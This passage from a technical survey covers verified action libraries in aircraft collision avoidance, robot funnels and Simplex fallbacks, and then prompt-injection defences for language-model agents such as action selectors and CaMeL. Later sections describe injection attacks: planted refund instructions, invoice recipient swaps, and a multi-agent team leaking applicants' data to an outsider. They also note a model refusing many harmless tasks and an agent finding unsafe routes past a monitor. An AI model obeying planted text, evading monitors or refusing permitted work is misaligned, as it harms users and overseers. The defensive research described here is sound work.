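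However, this comparison overstates the savings, because the 4 GiB version covers many more situations and stores a score for every advisory, while the Safety Nets only reproduce the best one. At one byte per grid point, a plain list of the best advisories for the two simplified systems would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than either Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce the larger Safety Net to about 20 MiB. They also warn that their sizes do not apply to a production system. The turning system fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and covering the full range of speeds could require about 1.2 billion grid points for each network. If a network still got 0.35% of those wrong, it would need about 4 million stored corrections. Compression could be worthwhile at that scale, but these experiments do not show how accurate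 the networks would be.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The main attraction of a Safety Net may be that it makes certification easier. Under guidance published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), developers of machine learning for aircraft will have to verify the trained model against precise requirements. They will also have to show that it behaves stably in all the conditions it is designed for, including rare ones, so testing a sample of situations will not be enough.

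EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse a model might perform on unseen inputs. It acknowledges in its guidance that the statistical formulas for this usually give limits too loose to be useful for large networks, as in the earlier example of a network with a million parameters. A Safety Net avoids this problem because its developers train and test it on every grid point, leaving no unseen inputs. Testing a model on its training data would be bad practice for most machine learning, but it makes sense when the aim is to copy a finite table.

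The rules are still changing, and EASA released a revised version of the guidance for consultation in June 2026. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have so far fitted some machine-learning systems, such as one that reads runway signs, into the existing certification process, but only up to the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. The more critical levels need new methods.

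### Between the grid points, and in the table itself

A Safety Net's guarantee applies only at the grid points, and these can be far apart. In the simplified turning system, directions are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 21,000 feet, a 4.5-degree change moves the intruder's apparent position about 1,650 feet sideways, more than three times the distance that counts as a collision. The original system interpolates instead of rounding, so its advice between grid points may differ from the Safety Net's.

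An earlier, 2021 version of Safety Nets had a stronger guarantee. Its developers used verification tools, including Reluplex, to compare the network with the table throughout each box of the grid, not just at single points. They stored every box where they could not confirm that the two agreed. But they did this for only one time band and one pair of speeds, which already required 304,000 boxes.

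Storing only the best advisory also discards the advisories' scores, which the original system, ACAS X, uses in flight. When its sensors are uncertain, ACAS X averages each advisory's scores over the situations the aircraft might be in. It also uses the scores to coordinate with other aircraft. If another aircraft sends the message "do not turn left", ACAS X adds a large penalty to left turns and picks the best remaining advisory. The table of mistakes in a Safety Net contains no second choice, so the guarantee does not cover this case.

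Like any other proof of safety, a Safety Net depends on a correct specification, and perfect agreement with the table would not show that the table is safe. The table's advisories minimise the expected penalty under a model of how pilots and intruders behave, and the designers chose the penalties to balance collisions against unnecessary alerts. In a simplified example from Sydney Katz and colleagues, the system issues no alert when it is too late for climbing or descending to prevent a collision, because an alert would add a penalty without helping. If the designers set the penalty for alerts too high or assumed that intruders fly more predictably than they do, a Safety Net would reproduce the resulting bad advice exactly.

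Checking the advice itself requires examining whole encounters, as Bak and Tran did. A Safety Net is well suited to their method because it already rounds every situation to a grid, so a proof of safety would apply to the system that flies and not just to an approximation of it. The proof would still have to assume limits on what the intruder can do, since no set of advisories can protect an aircraft from a faster one that is trying to hit it.

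## Verified manoeuvre libraries in robots and vehicles

ACAS Xu's advisories are only rates of turn, so proving it safe meant examining the networks that choose among them. Robot designers can build more of the safety into the library itself by storing complete manoeuvres, each with proven limits on where the robot could be at every moment during it. The selector then only has to find a manoeuvre that avoids every obstacle. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (Majumdar and Tedrake, 2017) presents such libraries for a simulated ground vehicle, a simulated four-propeller drone and a physical model aeroplane.

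### Funnels

A *funnel* is a region around a planned path that the robot provably stays inside while it runs one manoeuvre. The proof assumes that the robot starts in the funnel's entrance and that disturbances, such as gusts of wind, stay below a stated limit. The region covers speeds and angles as well as positions, and its width can change along the path.

Suppose a drone's controller halves its sideways error at every step, while the wind adds at most 0.1 metres. If the error is at most *r* before a step, it is at most 0.5*r* + 0.1 afterwards. A drone that starts within 0.4 metres of its path will therefore be within 0.3 metres after one step, then 0.25, 0.225 and 0.2125 after the next three. These limits form a funnel that extends 0.4 metres either side of the path at its entrance and 0.2125 metres at its exit. The limits hold for every sequence of such gusts, so there is no need to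 simulate them.

For a real robot, engineers look for a function *V*(*t*, *x*) that measures how far the state *x* is from the plan at time *t*, and a limit ρ(*t*) that marks the funnel's edge. The robot is inside the funnel when *V* ≤ ρ. It can never leave if *V* grows more slowly than ρ whenever the robot is on the edge, under every permitted disturbance. *V* resembles a Lyapunov function, but this condition only has to hold for the duration of one manoeuvre, and *V* may increase as long as the funnel widens faster.

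Majumdar and Tedrake compute each funnel before the robot moves:

1. An optimiser finds a path that the robot can physically follow.
2. Polynomials approximate the robot's equations of motion near that path. If *V* is also a polynomial, the condition at the edge becomes a claim that certain polynomials are never negative.
3. Such claims are hard to check in general. But a polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative, and standard software can search for a way to write it as one.
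4. The program adjusts *V*, ρ and sometimes the controller in turn, making the funnel smaller each time, until it stops improving.

A smaller funnel fits through narrower gaps. The search may miss the smallest one, which costs capability but not safety.

To save time, the program checked the condition at the edge at only 10 or 15 moments along each path. Majumdar and Tedrake acknowledge that this doesn't give an exact certificate, although earlier examples suggest that the error can be quite small.

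A robot can run two manoeuvres in succession only if the exit of the first funnel fits inside the entrance of the second. The drone above can follow its first manoeuvre with one whose entrance is 0.3 metres either side of the path, but not with one whose entrance is 0.2 metres. Flying the first manoeuvre for longer wouldn't help, because the wind keeps the guaranteed limit above 0.2 metres. Engineers can check every ordered pair in advance and store a list of which manoeuvres may follow which. The list serves the same purpose as a dwell time, since the robot normally changes manoeuvre only where the hand-over has passed its check.

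Because of the symmetry described earlier, the program can move a stored funnel to wherever the aeroplane is, so only the aeroplane's speed, tilt and rate of rotation have to fit the funnel's entrance.

### Checking each choice against the obstacles

The robot discovers obstacles only as it moves, so the planner has to check manoeuvres against them during the run. It goes through the funnels that can follow the current one in some order of preference, such as gentlest first. It tries to shift each funnel so that the entrance contains the robot's current state and no part of the funnel touches an obstacle. The robot runs the first manoeuvre that fits. The planner chooses again at the next hand-over, or sooner if the robot detects a new obstacle in the funnel or an unexpectedly strong disturbance pushes the robot out of it.

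The selector therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy. A neural network, or even an attacker, could set the order of preference, and the robot would still run only manoeuvres that had passed the check. But the checking program, the robot's estimate of its own state and its map of obstacles must all be right. Majumdar and Tedrake assume that the sensors report regions guaranteed to contain every obstacle, but note that real sensors sometimes miss one.

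A safe manoeuvre can still leave the robot facing a wall with no other manoeuvre that fits. The planner then uses a fallback mode. A ground vehicle could stop, a quadrotor could hover, and an aeroplane could point its nose up and hang from its propeller. The safety guarantee for the whole run depends on Majumdar and Tedrake's assumption that the fallback is safe from any state the robot might be in when the planner has to choose.

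They also worked out when the quadrotor could fly for ever without a collision and never need a fallback. The obstacles must be small enough to fly around and far enough apart for some funnel to fit between them. The drone must also fly straight until it is a set distance from the next obstacle, then choose a manoeuvre while it still has room to turn. These conditions are strict, but somebody could check them for a particular warehouse or orchard before using the drone there.

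The three libraries took hours rather than months to compute.

| | Ground vehicle (simulated) | Quadrotor (simulated) | Model aeroplane (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers describing the robot's state | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Manoeuvres | 20 | 20, plus steady flight | 40 |
| Computing time per funnel | 5–10 minutes | 20–25 minutes | about an hour for the first |
| Disturbance allowed for | speed anywhere from 9 to 11 metres per second | sideways acceleration of up to 0.1 m/s² | none in the first funnel |

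### What the trials found

The ground vehicle drove through 100 randomly generated fields of obstacles, seeing only three metres ahead. Majumdar and Tedrake compared the funnel planner with one that used the same 20 paths without funnels and always chose the path with the most clearance. The vehicle could not slow down or stop, even when it had no safe option, and every run continued until it hit something. It travelled considerably further overall with the funnels.

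In one example, the vehicle could go straight through a narrow gap between two obstacles or swerve around both. The swerve had more clearance if uncertainty was ignored, so the planner without funnels would choose it. But uncertainty about the vehicle's speed affects a swerve much more than a straight line, and only the funnel for the straight path missed both obstacles.

Verification improved performance in this comparison, but both planners had the same short list, so the trial doesn't show how much further a planner that could invent its own paths would have gone. The planner could check all 20 funnels about 50 times a second, which was fast enough to be practical.

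The aeroplane weighed 77 grams, had a wingspan of 44 centimetres and flew at about 12 miles per hour. Majumdar and Tedrake first flew a single manoeuvre 30 times from different starting states, and the aeroplane stayed inside its funnel every time. (By the earlier formula for tests without failures, 30 flights can only rule out a failure rate above about 15%, at 99% confidence.)

They then built 15 obstacle courses from poles and a hoop, and gave the planner the obstacles' positions only after launch. About 35% of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than the aeroplane's wingspan. The aeroplane completed 14 of the courses, and all five repeat flights on one of them succeeded. Flying through the 90-centimetre-wide hoop required sliding the funnels, because no stored path passed through the hoop's centre.

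On the remaining course, the aeroplane clipped a pole. The planner had chosen one of a few aggressive manoeuvres that required more from the control surfaces than they could deliver. Majumdar and Tedrake knew how to include these limits in the funnel calculation but had left them out to save computing time. The funnel was therefore wrong for the real aeroplane, and the manoeuvre passed a run-time check that it should have failed. With only 40 manoeuvres, an engineer could have checked each one for this problem before the first flight.

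The flights did not test the whole method. Each used only one manoeuvre, so there were no hand-overs between manoeuvres, and motion-capture cameras in the room supplied the positions of the aeroplane and the obstacles. The fallback was to switch off the propeller and glide, which usually brought the aeroplane to a safety net before it hit anything. The aeroplane had to do this after a few bad launches, and the researchers repeated those flights.

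Choosing one manoeuvre at a time also makes dead ends more likely. *PiP-X* (Jaffar and Otte, 2022) instead plans a chain of funnels all the way to the goal. When an obstacle appears or moves, it replaces only the affected part of the chain, which is much quicker than starting again. Jaffar and Otte tested it on a simulated quadrotor in a maze and a forest.

### Proving the selector and its modes together

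A funnel planner has the robot's position and speed and information about what is nearby, but some robots have to infer which mode they need from limited sensor data. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with a simulated racing car that has to drive around a track without hitting the walls. The track can be any sequence of five kinds of segment: straights, and left or right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. The car isn't given the sequence in advance.

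Each kind of segment has its own mode, in which a small neural network steers the car. Two trained networks cover all the modes, because each is mirrored for left turns and the 90-degree network is also used on straights. The car senses only the distance to the nearest wall in 21 directions, measured by LiDAR, a laser sensor. Other networks use these distances to identify the segment. One set detects when the car has left its current segment, and another network then picks the next mode. If it picks the wrong one, the first set should detect the error at the next reading and trigger another choice.

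Some mistakes are unavoidable. The LiDAR has a range of five metres, so a sharp turn looks like a straight until the corner is close enough. Ivanov and colleagues therefore don't assume that the car identifies its mode correctly. For each kind of segment, they define an entry region and an exit region, and prove two things:

- From anywhere in the entry region, the complete controller, including any wrong choices of mode, takes the car to the exit region without touching a wall.
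- Whatever segment comes next, a car in the exit region of the last one is in the entry region of the new one.

Together, these conditions cover tracks of any length with the segments in any order. The second is much like the rule for joining funnels, but the first is far harder to prove because it includes the selector.

The entry region was only about 8 centimetres wide, on a track 1.5 metres wide, and allowed the car's heading to vary by a fraction of a degree. Even so, the researchers had to split each of the four turns into 1,000 smaller problems, which took an average of 6 to 12 hours each, with some taking more than 60. The total was about 36,500 hours of computing, or 19 days on the researchers' 80-core machine if each problem used one core.

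The neural networks accounted for only about 5% of this time. Much of the difficulty came from the LiDAR, because each beam that might hit either of two walls creates another case to examine. The delay of a tenth of a second between the car's decisions also added a lot of computing time. With the delay ignored, each turn needed only 20 problems of two to three hours each.

In simulated drives on three example tracks, the car sometimes chose the wrong mode when it was far from a turn, but it corrected itself in time. Ivanov and colleagues also trained single networks to drive a whole track, but none completed a lap, even when they were several times larger. Dividing the job into modes therefore made the car more capable as well as easier to verify, although the researchers accept that a single network might have succeeded if it had been larger still or trained with a different reward.

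The tests were all in simulation, and the proof treats each LiDAR reading as an exact function of the car's position and heading. Extending the library also takes a lot of work. To add a sixth kind of segment, the researchers would have to retrain the networks that identify the mode, then repeat every proof about the existing turns, because those proofs include the networks. Adding a manoeuvre to a funnel library requires only one new funnel and its hand-over checks, and the old funnels remain valid.

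### A small switch and a verified fallback

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, observe that the complexity that makes learned robot controllers useful also makes them hard to trust. The *Simplex architecture* avoids having to verify such a controller by requiring proofs only for a simple fallback mode and the switch that activates it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes.

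*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs for sorting a list. One is fast but unverified, and the other is slow but proven correct. The system runs the fast program and checks that its output is in order, which is easy. If the output is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program, so the result is always correct.

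A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because it may be impossible to tell whether a turn of the wheel is correct. The switch instead checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards, which is easier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit now, and *recoverable* if the fallback, starting from there, would keep the system in recoverable states from then on. The drone described earlier, one metre up and falling fast, was in an admissible state but no longer a recoverable one.

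The switch lets the unverified controller act only if the system will still be recoverable when the switch can next intervene. Otherwise the fallback takes over. The system therefore stays recoverable whatever commands the unverified controller issues.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, its fallback is to brake at 8 m/s², and the switch checks every tenth of a second. The car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. But before the next check, the unverified controller might accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The car would then travel another 2 metres, reach 20.3 metres per second and need 25.8 metres to stop. To allow for this worst case, the switch has to take over when the wall is 27.8 metres away. If it checked only once a second, it would have to take over at 54.6 metres with the same fallback.

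Unlike a library in which every mode has a proof, Simplex lets designers make the unverified controller as open-ended as they like. How much it limits the system's capability depends mainly on the fallback, because a better fallback can recover from more states and so has to intervene less often. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can also replace the main controller without repeating the safety proof.

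#### A pendulum and a skipped step

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested such a switch on a real pendulum that a motor balances upright. A neural network with 769 learned numbers normally controlled the motor, with a simple standard controller as the fallback. The switch computed an index of instability, which was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback could recover.

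When the index reached 1, the fallback took over. The network regained control only when the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two. Calculating the index took less than half a millionth of a second. After a strong push, the network's commands made the pendulum less stable, and the fallback brought it back under control. The fallback could also take over if the network's command arrived late.

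However, the switch checked the pendulum's current state rather than its next one, so a single bad command could in principle have moved the pendulum beyond recovery before the switch reacted. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead, but they left this out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The problem never arose in their experiments. They also checked that estimate by sampling points on the region's edge, which cannot rule out an error between those points. The small part of a Simplex system that needs a proof can therefore lack a complete one.

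#### Finding the switching condition

For a complicated robot, working out which states are recoverable may be the hardest part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the main trade-off. A formula worked out in advance is quick to evaluate but often has to be cautious, which triggers the fallback too early. Calculating the robot's possible future positions while it moves can be more precise but takes more computing power. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* applies the second method to a car. The switch activates the fallback if the region the car could reach overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

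*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose fallback controller doesn't need to be verified in advance. The system checks specific sequences of commands as it runs and keeps a safe one in reserve in case the next check fails, so the fallback can be a neural network too. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

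Verifying the switch and the fallback does not ensure safety if one fault can disable both controllers. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, processors and memory among the shared parts that a safety case has to examine. For example, if the only camera fails to detect a pedestrian, the main controller won't brake and the switch won't intervene.

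A system can also be safe without being useful. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most run-time checks for vehicles cover matters such as collisions and staying on the road, and proposes checking whether a command would prevent the vehicle from finishing its journey. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant of Simplex in which the safe controller sends the complex one some information that helps it avoid triggering the fallback unnecessarily.

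### Driving planners with thousands of paths

Some driving systems choose from much longer lists of paths, without a proof for any of them. CoverNet, a 2020 system for predicting where cars will go over the next six seconds, used lists chosen so that every path in its training data was within a set distance of at least one path on the list. On the nuScenes data set, a distance of 8 metres required 64 paths, 4 metres required 415 and 2 metres required 2,206. Each time the distance was halved, the list became five or six times longer. This is roughly the growth expected from the earlier coverage calculation if two or three numbers are enough to describe most driving.

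Hydra-MDP, a planner from 2024, rates 8,192 paths for safety, progress and comfort and chooses the best. DiffusionDrive, from 2025, starts with only 20 typical paths and uses a neural network to reshape them for the scene ahead. DiffusionDrive scored 88.1 out of 100 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, while the best version of Hydra-MDP with a similar image network scored 86.5. This shows that a planner can do well with very few paths if it can adjust them, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of library size because the two planners differ in other ways.

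The adjustment removes most of a fixed list's benefit for verification, because the path the car finally follows may not be on the list. But even with a fixed list, engineers could verify little in advance beyond whether the car can physically follow each path, because each path's safety depends on the surroundings. Both kinds of planner therefore need a run-time check like those in funnel libraries or Simplex, and a newly generated path can go through the same check as a listed one.

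### Robot skills and language models

Household and delivery robots need to combine skills to complete longer tasks. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot with a finite set of neural networks, each trained to take it to a particular place. In the paper's example, a drone has to deliver a package to one building and then to another without flying over three others. A program divides the task into steps and calculates everywhere that each network might take the drone, given a limit on disturbances such as wind. It then searches for a sequence of networks that completes the task from every permitted starting point.

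The method does not assume that the networks are accurate. If a badly trained skill might take the drone over a forbidden building, the program won't use that skill for that step. The program may also fail to find a safe sequence when one exists, so the robot won't attempt a task it could have done safely.

A language model could propose the sequence instead, and the same calculation could check it before the robot moved, so a bad proposal would only cause a delay. But people give instructions in ordinary language, so somebody or something has to translate them into the formal task that the program checks proposals against. If the language model does the translation and leaves out one of the forbidden buildings, the program could approve a flight over it.

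*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a research agenda for robots in which large pretrained models help with perception, reasoning and planning. It places the learned system under a Simplex switch, which lets that system control the robot only while run-time checks justify it and otherwise hands control to a verified controller. The verified controller can be much simpler because it doesn't have to be able to finish the task.

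Simple fallbacks are harder to find for robots that work closely with people. Stopping is usually safe for a robot on wheels, but not for one that is helping somebody out of a bath. Proofs about movement also leave out most of what can go wrong when a language model misunderstands a request. A robot with a verified skill for fetching bottles can avoid every spill and collision and still bring bleach to somebody who asked for water.

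## Experiments with language models limited to fixed actions or templates

A robot might fetch bleach because its language model misunderstood the request or because somebody tricked the model. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to resist such attacks reliably. They therefore describe six design patterns that restrict what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. The furniture shop's assistant follows the strictest, the action-selector pattern.

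### What an action selector rules out

Suppose a customer asks where an order is, and somebody has planted text on the courier's tracking page that tells AI assistants to refund the order. The shop's assistant works in three steps:

1. The language model reads the customer's message and picks the mode "show the tracking".
2. Ordinary software fetches the tracking page and displays it to the customer.
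3. The assistant waits for the next message. The model never receives the page.

An agent that read the page to summarise it might obey the planted text. The action selector can't obey it, however the attacker words it, because the selector never reads the page. The defence therefore works even if nobody recognises the attack. The selector doesn't see the results of its actions either, so the result of one action can't trigger another.

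The customer's own message still reaches the model, so the model can still make a wrong selection, with or without an attack. Even an honest customer might paste in text from a malicious website.

Slots add another source of error. In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice contains an added instruction to send the money to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user. Both account numbers have the right format, so a check has to take into account where each value came from.

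A strict action selector avoids this attack because its model never reads the invoice. But the model then can't fill in the amount, so ordinary software has to copy it from a known field, which is impossible if every supplier lays out invoices differently. Bad slot values are also common when nobody is attacking. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic report in which the most frequent failures in tool use were choosing the wrong tool and giving it incorrect parameters.

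Few applications can work under the strictest pattern, the action selector. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list it as an option for only two of their ten case studies, a customer-service chatbot and an assistant that organises files on a computer. They say the file assistant would lose most of its usefulness. People want it for requests like "find all my tax documents", and it can't recognise a tax document without reading it. Many of the other applications, such as screening résumés and answering email, also require a model to read text written by strangers.

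### Fixing the plan instead of the list

The looser patterns let a model read untrusted text but limit what that text can change.

| Pattern | What the system fixes before reading untrusted text | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The list of actions, for all requests | Nothing, because no model reads it |
| Fixed plan | The sequence of actions for this request | The values that those actions use |
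| Fixed program | A program for this request, which may have branches | Those values, and which branch runs |
| One isolated model per document | The form of each model's answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |

For example, a user might ask an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before it sees any calendar entries, a model with a fixed plan commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. Text planted in an entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change the contents of the email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a monitor that enforces such plans by allowing or denying each tool call. The monitor can also withdraw some tools once the agent has read untrusted content.

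An attacker can do a lot within a plan that looks harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if a plan contains only "find files" and "move files", planted text could still lead the agent to find sensitive files and move them to a public folder.

These patterns also lack part of what made the shop's library checkable. The shop's staff approved twenty-four modes before the first customer arrived, whereas a model writes each plan or program after it receives a request. Engineers can establish in advance that untrusted text won't add actions to the plan, but nobody has checked that the plan does what the user wanted.

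### CaMeL and the cost of planning blind

The best-known fixed-program system is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses two language models. The planning model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. The other model reads untrusted text when the program needs something from it, such as a summary, but can't use tools. Its answers are stored in variables whose contents the planning model never reads. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, and can apply policies such as "never send private data to anyone not allowed to read it".

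Researchers usually test CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 70 tools for office work, messaging, banking and travel. It also includes planted instructions, so it measures both how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents by dividing the tools among two to four specialised agents and adding a coordinator to instruct them. This barely changed the difficulty. Unrestricted models completed 71.7% of the tasks on average, compared with 71.0% before. They then tested two restricted versions. In one, each agent runs CaMeL separately. The other, multi-CaMeL, also controls what the agents pass to each other. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the percentage of 949 attacks that succeeded against the unrestricted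 team.

| Model | Tasks: unrestricted | Tasks: separate CaMeL | Tasks: multi-CaMeL | Attacks: unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, 45 tasks without refusals | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 2.1 |

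Separate CaMeL reduced successful attacks to 0.5% or less for every model, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. (Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so the third row may better reflect ordinary use.)

Weaker models completed far fewer tasks under these security restrictions. GPT-4.1 completed less than a third as many tasks under multi-CaMeL as it did without restrictions. The two strongest models lost much less, probably because they are better at anticipating what a program will need. The size of the loss also depended on the type of task. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5's score fell only 5.4 percentage points under separate CaMeL, from 87.5% to 82.1%, while Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.0%.

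Most of the failures occurred because a CaMeL agent can only follow paths that its program already contains, whereas an unrestricted agent can add a step when it looks something up and finds that it needs one. Sometimes a maintenance agent had no data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the coordinator's program continued without accounting for the difference. The planning model also has to know the layout of every tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers added the layouts to the tool descriptions.

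Planning ahead is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the next click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), planning models write a program with branches for what might appear. With this method, larger commercial models retained up to 57% of their unrestricted performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded.

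These losses are considerable compared with what unrestricted agents could do by late 2026. The strongest models complete nearly nine in ten of these benchmark tasks, and they already resist almost all of the attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. If a company using GPT-5.5 adopted multi-CaMeL, its task completion rate would fall by about 21 percentage points, with no improvement in measured security. The benchmark tasks are also short. Planning everything in advance would probably reduce task completion more in a long software project, where most of the work depends on what the agent finds along the way.

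### When an agent is secure because it does nothing

Other researchers have measured much larger losses in task completion on the original AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a less restrictive defence, completed 59. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and completed 31.0% of tasks. It took about 27 seconds per run, compared with about 4 for the paper's own defence.

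*MetaPermit* (2026) gives a likely reason for some of these low scores. Its researchers ran CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and looked at 5,581 cases where both the attack and the user's task failed. In 84% of them, the agent made at most two tool calls. The model usually wrote a program that retrieved some information and then stopped. An attack can't succeed through an action the agent never reaches, so a model that writes poor programs will look very secure. The same design does far better with GPT-5.5, which suggests the low scores are partly due to how well the model suits the design.

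Counting blocked attacks or blocked actions is therefore a poor way to judge a restriction. In *The Verifier Tax*, the source of the earlier "John Doe" example, a monitor blocked 94% of an agent's unsafe actions. In most settings, the agent still completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly, because it found other unsafe routes. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) highlight this result in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty, since each rests on only one or two studies in narrow settings.

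### Attacks that fit inside the plan

Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's policies, so their results measure only the effect of fixing the program. Policies are meant to catch attacks that leave the program unchanged but corrupt the values it uses. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with and without policies. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. With them, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The paper also presents a successor, RANDORI, which had near-perfect security on the banking tasks and completed about as many of them as an unrestricted agent. If that holds elsewhere, much of the drop in completed tasks comes from how CaMeL enforces policies.

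Two attacks succeeded in an unexpected way. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool. The program was fixed, but it would carry out whatever instructions the file contained. A fixed library of behaviours has the same defect if one of them is to run any script it is given.

Ordinary branches create a milder version of this problem. Suppose the shop's program is "if the customer's photo shows damage, refund the order; otherwise, send reply 9". A customer who sends a misleading photo gets a refund through a branch that the planning model wrote. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this *branch steering*. An outsider can cause this selection error on purpose, and fixing the program in advance doesn't prevent it.

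If a user asks an agent to pay the attached bill, whatever it says, both the amount and the recipient have to come from the bill, so Yan and colleagues' distinction between values from the user and values from the invoice no longer helps. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that attacks exploiting such requests are among the few that remain possible against four independently designed systems, including CaMeL. Someone who knows which companies the user normally pays could catch a false bill, but the request doesn't include that information.

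Agents that are each secure can also be insecure as a team, as with the pairs of safe agents in Spera's proof. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One read a database, another sent messages, and a coordinator instructed both. The user asked for a summary of some job applications, and the database contained a planted instruction. The first agent and the coordinator both treated this instruction as data, but the coordinator then pasted the summary into its instructions for the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treats its instructions as trusted, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

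Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, any such team with at least one untrusted data source has this weakness. Multi-CaMeL removes it by making agents send instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data.

#### What no successful attacks can mean

None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, either with or without CaMeL. If these attacks were a random sample of those the agents will face, the true success rate would be below about 0.4% in both cases, at 95% confidence. But real attackers keep trying until something works. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people attacked agents this way and had some success against every leading model.

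The test result would be the same whether a model usually ignores planted instructions or the design ensures they never reach the planning model. Multi-CaMeL deserves more trust because the argument from its structure also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. That argument assumes a correct implementation, and CaMeL's tracking has gaps. For example, it can label a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined which branch of the code set it.

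Experiments are much better at estimating the average loss of capability, although the benchmark can distort that estimate too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's contents. No agent could complete that task, so scores under attack understate every design's capability.

### Output formats and room to reason

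Many systems restrict the format of a model's output without fixing its plan. A shop's software might require the model to answer in JSON, a standard text format for data, with one field for its reasons and another for the number of the mode it chooses. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that such requirements could make models much worse at reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 76% in free text to 49% when it had to answer in a set JSON layout.

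The format itself may not always have caused the problem. In another task, which required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasons when it used a setting that guarantees valid JSON. It therefore answered without working anything out first, a restriction that harms performance according to the earlier proof about fixed answers.

Tam and colleagues also found cases where a restriction helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash was considerably better at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses when it had to answer in JSON. They suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented some errors. Choosing a diagnosis from a list is more like the shop assistant's job than solving a mathematics problem is.

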